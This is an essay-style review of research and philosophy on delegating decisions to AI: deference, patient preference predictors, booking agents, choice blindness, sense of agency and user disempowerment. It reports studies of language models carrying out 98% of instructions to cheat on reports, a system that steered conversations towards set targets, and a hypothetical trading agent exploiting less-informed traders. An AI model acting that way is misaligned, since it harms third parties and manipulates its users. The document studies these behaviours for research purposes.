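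Raz thought that an authority's directive should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons behind it. This replacement worries Wood, but it also makes deference useful. Suppose a doctor classifies 80 out of 100 scans correctly and a program classifies 95 correctly. If she always follows the program, she will get 95 right. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will get 80 right. To do better than 95, she must tell which disagreements are the program's mistakes. The experiments with bad advice therefore don't show that deferring is generally unwise.

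Wood acknowledges that some philosophers defend deference to machines, citing Fritz's *Deference to opaque systems and morally exemplary decisions* (2024), which does so for highly reliable decision support systems. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) similarly argues that people can trust a model without understanding its workings if it is reliable and they can justify using it. Most patients couldn't follow a radiologist's reasoning either, but they aren't foolish to accept her diagnosis.

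Deferring on moral questions seems worse. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), imagines an app that answers them. Somebody who needs the app to tell him whether to visit his dying father seems to be missing something, even if the answer is right. But Howell points out that a person who can't work out the right answer without great difficulty may do wrong if he refuses to defer, so deference can be the best choice available even when it falls short of the ideal.

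Raz later added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A program might arrange happier marriages than people do, but most people would still want to choose their own spouse.

Wood, by contrast, claims that someone who simply defers to a machine stops acting as an agent. This fits an analyst who has drifted into approving whatever label appears on the screen. It is less convincing for a doctor who has studied a program's record on patients like hers and decides to follow it for one type of scan. She has made a choice she could defend to a patient. She has given up only the verdict on each scan, and Wood allows commanders to give up something similar when they set a weapon's policy and leave the individual shots to the machine.

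Wood could reply that the commander has decided what the weapon is to destroy, while an analyst whose policy is to approve whatever the software recommends has decided only whose recommendations to follow. The difference is real, but it concerns what people decide before they defer, so it doesn't support the broader claim that deferring ends their agency.

Raz's account doesn't settle the matter in favour of deference either, because serving a person's reasons is different from carrying out their will. If the guide ties up the hiker and drags her down the mountain, he may serve her reasons extremely well. Her descent carries out her will only if she decided to follow him.

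### Predicting what a patient would choose

A proposal from medicine tests both views, because it concerns people who can no longer decide anything. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube.

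In many countries, the relative who decides for S must try to choose as she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The article cites a systematic review that found relatives got the answer wrong in about a third of cases, and Earp and colleagues describe relatives as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

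*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use traits such as age, gender and religion to predict what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this would treat S as an average of people like her.

Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor, or P4, a language model with extra training on text by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts and answers to questions about treatment. It might predict that S would want to continue tube feeding even if most women of her age would not. They knew of no such system at the time and argued from related successes, including models that predict people's film ratings, but admitted that it is "no small leap" from films to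 life-or-death decisions. Nobody can ask S whether the prediction is right, and language models can sound confident even when they have little evidence.

Later writers disagree about the plan. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects it and proposes a different AI-based predictor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* is more hopeful, pointing out that these cases often have no single best treatment because the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Unlike whether a scan shows a tumour, the right answer about S's feeding tube may depend on how she would weigh them.

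Suppose S had written a directive telling doctors to stop tube feeding if she spent six months in a vegetative state with no realistic hope of recovery. Doctors who followed it would be carrying out her will, because she had made a definite decision and could revise it until she lost capacity. After that, like someone who has released a weapon that nobody can recall, she could not change course, though a new treatment might appear that she would have wanted to try. And as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes, most people never write a directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in.

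If S left no instructions and the hospital consults a P4, even a perfect prediction can't carry out her decision, because she never made one. She is in the same position as the man whose shopping program ordered the tent he would have chosen, except that the program could have asked him. Following an accurate prediction may still be the best way to respect her values, and better than following a frightened relative's guess.

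Earp and colleagues reject the objection that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't appreciate her reasons. A husband who correctly remembers what she wanted may not know her reasons either, and nobody thinks relying on him fails to respect her. This seems a good reply, but the husband remembers something she actually wanted, whereas a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might supply a preference she never formed.

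Wood's worry about deference looks different in the husband's case. If he accepts the P4's answer, he gives up his own judgement about what S would have chosen. The rule of substituted judgement leaves him little else to decide, much as a standing rule can for an officer with a target list. But the medical rule exists to keep the husband's own preferences out of the decision. He may be letting S die when he desperately wants to keep her alive, and it would be odd to complain that the decision leaves out his will.

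### Choosing an outcome and choosing a decider

Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a P4, which data it may use, and how much weight it should have against their relatives' opinions. S might have written, "If I can't decide, do what the P4 predicts." When her doctors consult the P4, they are carrying out her decision. But if it recommends tube feeding, she decided only that her doctors should follow the P4, not that she should be tube-fed.

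Whether the person chose an outcome or only a decider separates many of the good cases of handing over a decision from the doubtful ones. Ulysses chose to hear the song and stay on the ship. The smokers also chose an outcome, as does a patient who refuses tube feeding in writing, or a commander who uses the advance control directives that Devitt proposed. In all of these cases, somebody can compare what happened with what the person chose. If S chose only a decider, somebody can check only whether the doctors consulted the right one.

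Choosing who decides can overlap with choosing the outcome. Someone who lets her sister pick the restaurant, knowing that her sister always picks the Thai place, has more or less chosen Thai food. A man who likes two flats equally and tosses a coin has decided to take either one. The coin makes no decision, but he is still acting as an agent because he looked at both flats and would be content with either. Choosing a decider comes closer to choosing an outcome when the person knows what the decider is likely to pick and has ruled out unacceptable outcomes. S could do this by reading the P4's answers to sample cases and adding an instruction that nobody should keep her on a ventilator for more than a month.

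People can also want a particular person to decide for them. In a study that Earp and colleagues cite, 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Suppose S had been one of them and had written that her husband should decide, even if he might get it wrong. If the hospital overruled him because a P4 was more accurate, the hospital might give her the treatment she would have preferred and still go against her will.

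In other cases, a person picks a decider without knowing what it is likely to choose, and cares only that the result is good. Raz's account can justify this if the decider judges better than she does. She exercises her will in choosing the decider, but the result carries out her will only in the sense that she agreed to accept whatever it chose.

That agreement also covers only the decider she chose. If the hospital replaces S's P4 with a version trained on different data, and the new version reverses the old one's prediction, her signature alone doesn't justify her doctors in following it. They would be relying on a predictor she didn't choose, much as Otto relies on an entry he didn't write when his notebook has been altered.

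## How much can an AI system fill in before the choice stops being the user's?

A person can choose an outcome, as Ulysses did, or choose only who decides, as S might have done by naming the P4. People who give a job to an AI agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal, usually do some of each. A teacher who types "Book me a weekend in Ghent, the second one in May" has chosen a city and a date. She has left the agent to complete this partial plan by choosing the train, the hotel and the kind of ticket.

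### From one sentence to a booking

Even this simple request leaves a lot open, and the agent settles some of it before it looks at a single train.

| What the agent does | What it settles | How the teacher could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets the request | Whether the weekend starts on Friday night, and whether "book" means "pay" | The agent restates the request and she corrects it |
| Plans | Which sites to search, and whether to fix the train or the hotel first | She reads the plan before the search begins |
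| Selects | Which train, hotel and ticket | She picks from a shortlist |
| Acts | When to spend her money | She approves the payment, or cancels afterwards |
| Reports back | Which details she hears about | She asks for the rest while she can still change them |

The early steps limit the later ones. If the agent searches only a site that doesn't list guesthouses, she will never see a guesthouse, however long her shortlist is. The last step matters more than it seems to, because a message that gives the train times correctly but leaves out that the ticket is non-refundable may keep her from noticing that she had a decision to make.

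In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate if the agent needs her approval to pay, and a switch if it pays and she then has a day to cancel. It matters which choices the agent brings back to her, because an agent that asked about everything would save her no work, and by the tenth question she would probably be approving things without reading them.

### Counting the choices

The teacher's share of the decision might be measured in bits, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose she could go to any of four cities on any of four weekends, take any of four trains, stay at any of four hotels and travel on any of four kinds of ticket. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible trips. Picking one of two equal options takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so picking one trip out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Her request settles the city and the weekend, which cuts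 the possibilities sixteenfold to 64 and so fixes 4 bits. The agent fixes the other 6 when it books one of the 64 trips.

If the agent instead offers her a shortlist of four, it narrows 64 trips to 4, which is 4 bits, and she supplies the last 2 bits by choosing one. Her share rises from 4 bits to 6, and the agent's falls from 6 to 4.

This count treats every halving of the options as equally important. Suppose her father is waiting for an operation, and she may have to cancel at a day's notice. Two of the four kinds of ticket are refundable, so whether she gets a refundable one is a single bit, but it could matter more to her than everything else the agent settles. The next table puts an invented price on each choice, equal to how much more the best option is worth to her than the worst.

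| Choice | Who settles it | Bits | Ordinary weekend | Father awaiting an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Teacher | 2 | £200 | £200 |
| Weekend | Teacher | 2 | £150 | £150 |
| Train | Agent | 2 | £10 | £10 |
| Hotel | Agent | 2 | £30 | £30 |
| Ticket | Agent | 2 | £10 | £400 |

She fixes 4 of the 10 bits whether or not her father is ill. But she has settled 88% of the money at stake on an ordinary weekend (£350 of £400) and only 44% when he is ill (£350 of £790).

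A shortlist can go wrong in the same way. If the agent ranks trips by price, all four on the list may have non-refundable tickets, and her 2 bits of choice will decide only the train and hotel. Four trips that differed only in the ticket would also give her 2 bits, but would let her make the choice she needed to make.

The count also depends on how finely we divide the options. If the railway lets passengers pick any of 16 seats, the 64 remaining trips become 1,024, and the agent's share rises from 6 bits to 10, even if the user doesn't care where she sits. The count also assumes that the agent might book any of the trips she left open. If she knows that the agent always books the cheapest trip, and knows roughly what trips cost, she has nearly chosen the trip herself, unless the agent ranks a hotel higher because it pays a commission.

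A better test, as with the weapon that had one warhead and found six tanks, is whether she would have been content with any of the trips her request allowed. She probably would have been content with any of the trains. But she never thought about the ticket, and as with the man whose shopping program ordered him a tent, guessing what she would have said doesn't make it her decision. The agent can guess which train she wants because so little depends on it, but the ticket matters more, so the agent could ask "Might you need to cancel?" Her one-word answer would make that choice hers.

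That only works if the agent can tell which choices matter to her. It may have learned that people often regret non-refundable tickets, but not been told that her father is ill. She can help by mentioning what she would mind as well as what she wants.

### Counting the steps

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures people's reliance on AI by counting the steps of work it saved them. Software records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screens, and language models group these into steps and mark the ones that involved AI. A model then describes how an average person would have done each of those steps without AI. If the person took *n* steps and the version without AI has *m*, the score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*. For example, a programmer who takes 10 steps, 2 of them with AI, might have needed 12 steps to do those 2 by hand. The version without AI then has 8 + 12 = 20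 steps, and the score is (20 − 10)/20, or 0.5.

In a test of the measure, 40 freelance developers built small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher for the hurried group. The average was 0.451 for the hurried developers and 0.308 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the hurried group, but that difference was less clear (p = 0.072). The developers' own ratings of their mental effort hardly differed between the groups.

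This is a measure of effort, and it may not show who decided what. A developer who works out the whole design and asks the AI to type it up may score high, although she made every decision she cared about. Another who asks the AI which design to use, accepts the answer and types the code himself will score low.

The study offers some evidence of this. Hurried developers used AI more to carry out subtasks (38.5% of labelled interactions, against 29.6%) and more often reused its output directly (25.6% against 11.9%). Unhurried developers, who had four hours, used it more for planning (39.8% against 33.3%). Padmakumar and colleagues read the unhurried pattern as a sign of greater agency, partly because these developers also rejected more of the AI's output. That may be right, but a program's largest choices are made in planning. Whether the unhurried developers kept those choices depends on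 whether they challenged the AI's plans or adopted them.

Afterwards the developers answered ten questions about how their programs worked. Those with higher scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, too weak in a group of 40 to distinguish from no relationship. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of people who relied on AI a good deal and still understood their programs. Leaving out people who don't fit a trend will strengthen almost any trend, so the second figure is weak evidence. Five of the 11 people left out said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it so as not to be limited to "one line of thinking".

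The researchers acknowledge that they tested the score only against time pressure and only on programming. The score also depends on a model's estimate of what an average person would do. Human judges found over 85% of a sample of these invented steps plausible, but a beginner and an expert would do the same job differently. Steps are also an imperfect measure of thought. A developer who looks out of the window for a minute and decides to drop a feature has made a real decision that the recording doesn't show.

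### Leaving the awkward part unsaid

The teacher left the ticket open because she hadn't thought about it, but people can also leave something open because they would rather not say what they think.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with die rolls. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each pip they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. They wrote a rule saying what to report for each of the six numbers, chose one of three sets of example data to train the machine on, or set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five notches in between.

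| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Machine, with example data | About 50% |
| Machine, with a dial for its goal | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a first study with 597 people and a second with 801, where people could choose whether to delegate. About half chose to delegate, whichever kind of instruction was available.

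Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more with the dial because they don't have to admit to themselves that they are lying. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" means spelling out a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can ask for money and leave the lie to the machine. Vagueness doesn't explain all the cheating, because honesty also fell from 95% to about 75% when people had to write the rule out, which the researchers hadn't expected. The format could also account for some of the gap, since people may be more likely to compromise when choosing among seven dial settings than when filling in a list of six numbers.

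Measured in bits, the person who set the dial decided less than the person who wrote the rules. She picked one of seven settings, and the rule-writer picked one of 46,656 possible rules (six possible reports for each of six rolls). But a person who turns the dial all the way to profit, expecting the machine to report sixes, has decided on the false reports about as firmly as someone who wrote them down. She foresees the result and wants it, and the machine produces it in the way she expected. Her intention was definite even though her instruction was vague and never mentioned lying, so the machine carries out her will.

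Some people who turned the dial may not have had such an intention. They may have thought of it as a setting in a game and never asked what the machine would do. In a separate check on the example data, people's most common predictions of the machine's behaviour were accurate, so at least in that version of the task, many could have foreseen the result. But we can't tell from the honesty rates which of them did. One way to find out would be to tell people, before payment, that the machine is about to report six sixes in a row, and see who objects.

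In another experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as users of AI agents do. According to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), one participant told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The addition makes it hard to read the instruction as leaving the choice open. Writers classified 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat. Independent readers classified 40% that way, and most of the difference was in requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have asked for more than they admitted, or the readers may have been too suspicious.

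Someone who receives a hint has to decide whether to act on it. In this experiment and a similar one about tax evasion, human helpers followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024 or earlier, complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The most effective safeguard was a line at the end of the user's message forbidding false reports under any circumstances. These models were therefore more likely than human helpers to carry out an intention that a person preferred to hint at rather than state.

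People also did this without giving any instruction. When participants could see the past reports of machines and humans and pick one to report for them, they preferred the dishonest ones. They chose only who would report, but they could roughly predict the new reports from the past ones.

### Guessing the target

Some users can give hardly any instruction. A brain-computer interface lets people with paralysis move a cursor or a robotic arm using signals from their brain. Reading these signals through the scalp avoids surgery, but the signals are noisy. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, added AI copilots that help work out what the user is trying to do and complete the movement, an arrangement called shared autonomy. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the rate without one.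 The participant could also use a robotic arm to move blocks to new places one after another, which was impossible without the copilot. The task used four blocks, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

When a robotic arm picks up a block for someone, the person doesn't decide most of the details of the movement. This doesn't seem to threaten their will, since people who can move their own arms don't choose the angle of each joint either. The target is less clear, because if the copilot is guessing which block the person wants, it might be choosing for them as well as moving the arm.

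If the person has already settled on a block, the copilot is guessing at an actual decision, whereas a P4 makes a prediction about a patient who never decided. But a guess can be right without depending on the person's decision.

Suppose a man with such an arm has coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth, and his copilot uses both his brain signals and his habits. One morning he wants tea, and the signal is three times as likely to come from someone who wants tea as from someone who wants coffee. His habit favours coffee by 9 to 1, so the combined odds favour coffee by 3 to 1, and the arm brings him coffee. He gets tea only if the signal favours it by more than 9 to 1. A machine that ignored his brain signals and always brought coffee would be right 90% of the time without ever carrying out his choice. Whether a machine carries out his choice depends on whether he would have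 got tea if he had wanted it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly asked what a weapon would do if there were no children at the target.

The block experiment does well by this standard because the blocks and their destinations were random. A copilot couldn't succeed by learning that its user usually wants the red one, so it had to rely on signals from the user. In daily life people have habits, and a copilot that used them could be more accurate overall but worse at noticing when a person wants something unusual. A reliable way to cancel would help, though the cancel signal would be subject to the same noise.

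If the man hasn't made up his mind, the copilot has no target to infer. A small fluctuation in the signal might lead it to select the coffee. He might then drink it happily, and an observer couldn't tell that he hadn't chosen it.

*AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Carle Illinois College of Medicine, 2025) reports Lee's hope that such systems will let people do things for which they now need constant help. Comparing a copilot to a caregiver is fair, because caregivers also sometimes guess what a person wants. A caregiver can ask "Tea today?" and wait for an answer. A copilot that did the same when two drinks were about equally likely would bring the wrong one less often.

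### Who made the picture?

U.S. copyright law has to settle a version of this question because it protects only what a human author has created. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company that had copied a photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had arranged the scene. The camera filled in every fold of the cloth, but Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

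In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. To illustrate, it asked an image generator for a cat with spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of instructions about lighting and style. The image included the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt asked for. The system also filled in the cat's breed and pose, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper.

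The Office compared prompting with commissioning. People can be authors of work that somebody else carries out, but only if carrying it out is "rote or mechanical". In one case, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave its sculptor detailed suggestions, but that did not make it an author. In another, a man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and relabel a set of maps was the author, because the printer only had to follow his directions.

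The Office thinks repeating the prompt doesn't help, because the result of each attempt is still left to chance. Some commenters disagreed, including a publishers' association that compared a user who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it looks right. The law professor Daniel Gervais, by contrast, compared such a user to someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one. The painter seems the better comparison when each revision changes the part the user wanted to change, and the gallery seems better when each revision produces a whole new picture. The Office accepts that tools for altering a chosen region of an image may give users enough control.

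Japanese guidelines from 2024, which the Office summarises, also call for case-by-case decisions, but they include the number of attempts and the user's selection among the results as relevant factors. Picking one image out of 600 takes just over 9 bits by the measure used for the teacher's trip, more than twice what her request fixed, but that selection doesn't count by itself under American law.

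American courts have ruled on an easier case. Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that he said a computer had created autonomously. A federal court held in 2023 that copyright requires a human author, and an appeals court agreed in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the decision fits with an earlier one about photographs taken by a monkey. Since Thaler claimed no part in making the picture, these rulings don't settle how much a person must contribute to count as the author.

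Jason Allen's case comes closer. He used the image generator Midjourney and as many as 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"*. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated material from his claim. Allen sued, and in August 2025 he compared using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Office replied in a January 2026 brief that he had picked his favourite from a set of machine-made images and modestly revised it (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026).

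We can't tell from the number of prompts whether the picture carried out Allen's intention. If he had a scene in mind from the start and rejected hundreds of images that didn't match it, he was like Anscombe's shopper, whose basket has to match his list. If he found out what he wanted only when he saw it, he chose a picture he liked, but only after the machine had produced it.

Copyright also demands more than will-extension does, because it doesn't protect ideas. If a café owner wants any picture of a cat with a newspaper for her window, a system that generates one carries out her will, even if it adds the human hand she didn't ask for. She still isn't the picture's author. The order to destroy every armoured vehicle in D-14 would also be only an idea by copyright's standard, but it was definite enough for a weapon to carry out.

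The law is useful here because it can divide a result into parts. An artist gave an AI system her own drawing of a masked face among roses, with a prompt asking for a realistic "cyborg woman". The Office registered the finished picture, but only for what remained visible of the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. The artist made no claim to the realistic lips or the lighting. The teacher's booking can be divided in the same way. She chose Ghent and the weekend, and any of the trains would have suited her. The agent did nothing she had told it not to do, but she never decided to risk losing the price of the ticket if her father's operation came up.

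## Can people tell when a system is replacing or reshaping their intentions?

The teacher would notice at once if her agent booked a weekend in Bruges, but she might not notice if it swapped the hotel she had picked for a similar one. If a friend asked why she liked the replacement, she might even give a reason. Psychologists have tested how often people miss such swaps.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

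In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants pointed out only 13% of these swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. *Recomposing the Will* (Hall, Johansson and de Léon, 2013) describes people who justified their choice by features, such as earrings, that only the face they had not chosen had.

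The researchers call this effect choice blindness, and they also found it outside the laboratory. Shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, and the researchers then secretly gave them the one they had rejected. The shoppers noticed fewer than half of these swaps, even though the pairs included flavors as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In another experiment, people filled in a survey about moral questions, and the researchers used a hidden strip of glue to replace some statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that such an action is wrong. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, they noticed half of the reversals on topics in the news and fewer of those on general principles.

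Grassi and colleagues doubt that people are so blind to their own choices. They argue that someone may notice a swap but not mention it, perhaps because she thinks she pressed the wrong key or doesn't want to accuse the experimenter. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people in total and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people reported the swap, and people also failed to report swaps they had noticed. The researchers call this conclusive evidence of covert detection. It is good evidence that failing to report a swap doesn't prove someone missed it, but pupils might also react to something a person never becomes aware of.

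A person can fail to notice that their answer was changed without changing their mind. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces for likeability and later showed them some ratings that were off by three points out of ten. Participants missed about 41% of these changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the false rating only 3% of the time.

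*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the method to people who compare two AI answers and pick the better one, a task companies use to train their models. Some participants who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. So a person's reasons can reveal what she chose even when she hasn't objected to the wrong result.

These disagreements matter more for how well people know their own minds than for whether an assistant did what its user decided. On either view, a person may calmly explain a result she didn't choose. So a company can't show that its agent carried out customers' decisions by pointing out that the customers defend what the agent bought.

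### The feeling of being in control

Choice blindness begins with a decision the person made herself. To learn how people experience machines that do more of the work, psychologists study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. They distinguish this immediate feeling from the judgement a person makes when asked whether she caused the outcome.

Many studies measure the feeling of control through intentional binding. When a person presses a key and a tone follows, she tends to experience the two events as closer together in time than they were. In early experiments, when the movement was involuntary, the gap seemed longer than it was. Researchers can therefore ask people to estimate the gap in milliseconds and treat short estimates as a sign that those people felt in control.

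Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with people supervising a simulated aircraft. In the task, as described in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, an alarm warned of a conflict, and the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The simulator then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. There were four levels of automation, which differed in how much of this procedure the autopilot took over. The more it took over, the longer people judged the gap between pressing the button and seeing the result to be. These estimates were also related to people's judgements of how much control they had.

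*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates the feeling of agency from the judgement of it. People moved a cartoon ghost left or right to collect points. In one condition they pressed an arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the ghost moved that way. In the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The 47 people in the analysis experienced the gap between their key press and the voice as shortened, but not the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. Whether they pressed an arrow key or the space bar made no difference to either. When asked who had caused the movement, however, people mostly credited themselves if they had chosen the direction and mostly didn't if they had pressed the space bar.

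When the player pressed "left" and got "left", her decision was carried out, in the sense used here. Her judgement was a better guide to this than the measure, which detected no feeling of agency for the result. The voice followed a fixed script, so the experiment can't show how people feel about an assistant that works out the steps for itself.

Binding is also a disputed measure. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) reviews experiments in which binding occurred even when a mechanical device caused the second event, and others in which it was no stronger for a voluntary movement than for one imposed by somebody else. Binding may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what started it. If so, Berberian's participants may simply have noticed, correctly, that the button was doing less.

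Even a perfect measure of this kind would concern the link between an action and its result, whereas will-offloading usually happens earlier, when the person decides what to do. Toida studies the magician's "force", a technique for steering a spectator to a particular card while she feels that she chose freely. The magician may place one card where her hand will most easily reach it, or ask her to name one of two cards and then keep or discard it, whichever leads to the card he predicted. Spectators in experiments still report that they chose freely.

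Wen and colleagues built such techniques into an AI system that steered conversations towards a preset target. According to Toida, the people it steered still reported relatively high agency. So people can feel agency when something else has guided their decision, and can lack that feeling when a machine does what they decided.

### An assistant that fits like a glove

An anonymous draft, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, suggests that the better an assistant suits its user, the more its actions will feel like the user's own. It describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The trades look like ones she would make, so she approves them all. Under pressure to earn more, the agent starts to exploit price gaps in thinly traded shares, at the expense of people with less market information. She can see these trades on her screen, but she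 mistakes them for her own strategy working well.

The draft offers a theory and some predictions but no experiment. It cites research finding that YouTube's autoplay and recommendations made people feel less in control, and other work finding that well-designed automation made people feel more in control. Its explanation is that automation feels natural when it matches what people want and alien when it overrides it.

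If that is right, the investor's feeling is mostly evidence that the trades are familiar. The copilot that always brought coffee would have felt familiar on nine mornings out of ten, whether or not it responded to what its user wanted. The investor could learn more by deciding to sell her oil shares and seeing whether the agent stops buying them.

She might reply that she has looked at the trades and approves of them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people act freely when they endorse the desires that move them. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) draws on his view to discuss whether someone can fully own a plan that an assistant predicted or carried out for her. Endorsement does seem to matter, because it takes more than familiarity. But three years with the agent may also have affected what she is willing to endorse.

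### Who has the final say on what to believe?

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* describes one way this can happen. A person offloads a belief when she adopts it because of what an AI system told her, acts on it, and continues to hold it. She can meet the first condition even if she feels she thought the matter through herself, because it depends on where the belief came from.

Someone who asks a chatbot to research a policy and then makes up her own mind has delegated the research but still decides what to believe. She offloads the belief if she accepts a claim mainly because the chatbot endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the chatbot keeps agreeing. The distinction is useful, but deciding for herself may mean little if the chatbot picked every argument she read.

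In one of the article's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. He keeps going there and comes to see himself as a Waitrose sort of person, though by his own values he would have preferred the cheaper Aldi. In the contrasting case, he asks for good prices and good quality, learns that Aldi is cheaper but slightly further away, and goes there. The chatbot did more work for him in the second case, but he had told it what he cared about, so he could check its answer against those priorities.

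One offloaded belief can also lead to many others. A person who lets a chatbot tell her which newspapers are reliable may then form a hundred beliefs from those newspapers without asking the chatbot anything else.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. For example, someone short of time who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a building project, and submit one that doesn't express her view.

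A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI may lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
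| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over actions that depend on her values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

In this sample, 0.018% is about 270 conversations. In some of them, users who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

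The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. Claude assigned them, and more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating. But the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counted as close enough to "severe".

The researchers count deference as disempowering only if the result doesn't fit the person's values. Someone who obeys a chatbot about whether to leave her husband, and is happier for it, might therefore not count as disempowered, even if she has offloaded the decision.

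Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to replace or reshape their intentions. They may not have noticed this happening, or they may have wanted to be told what to do.

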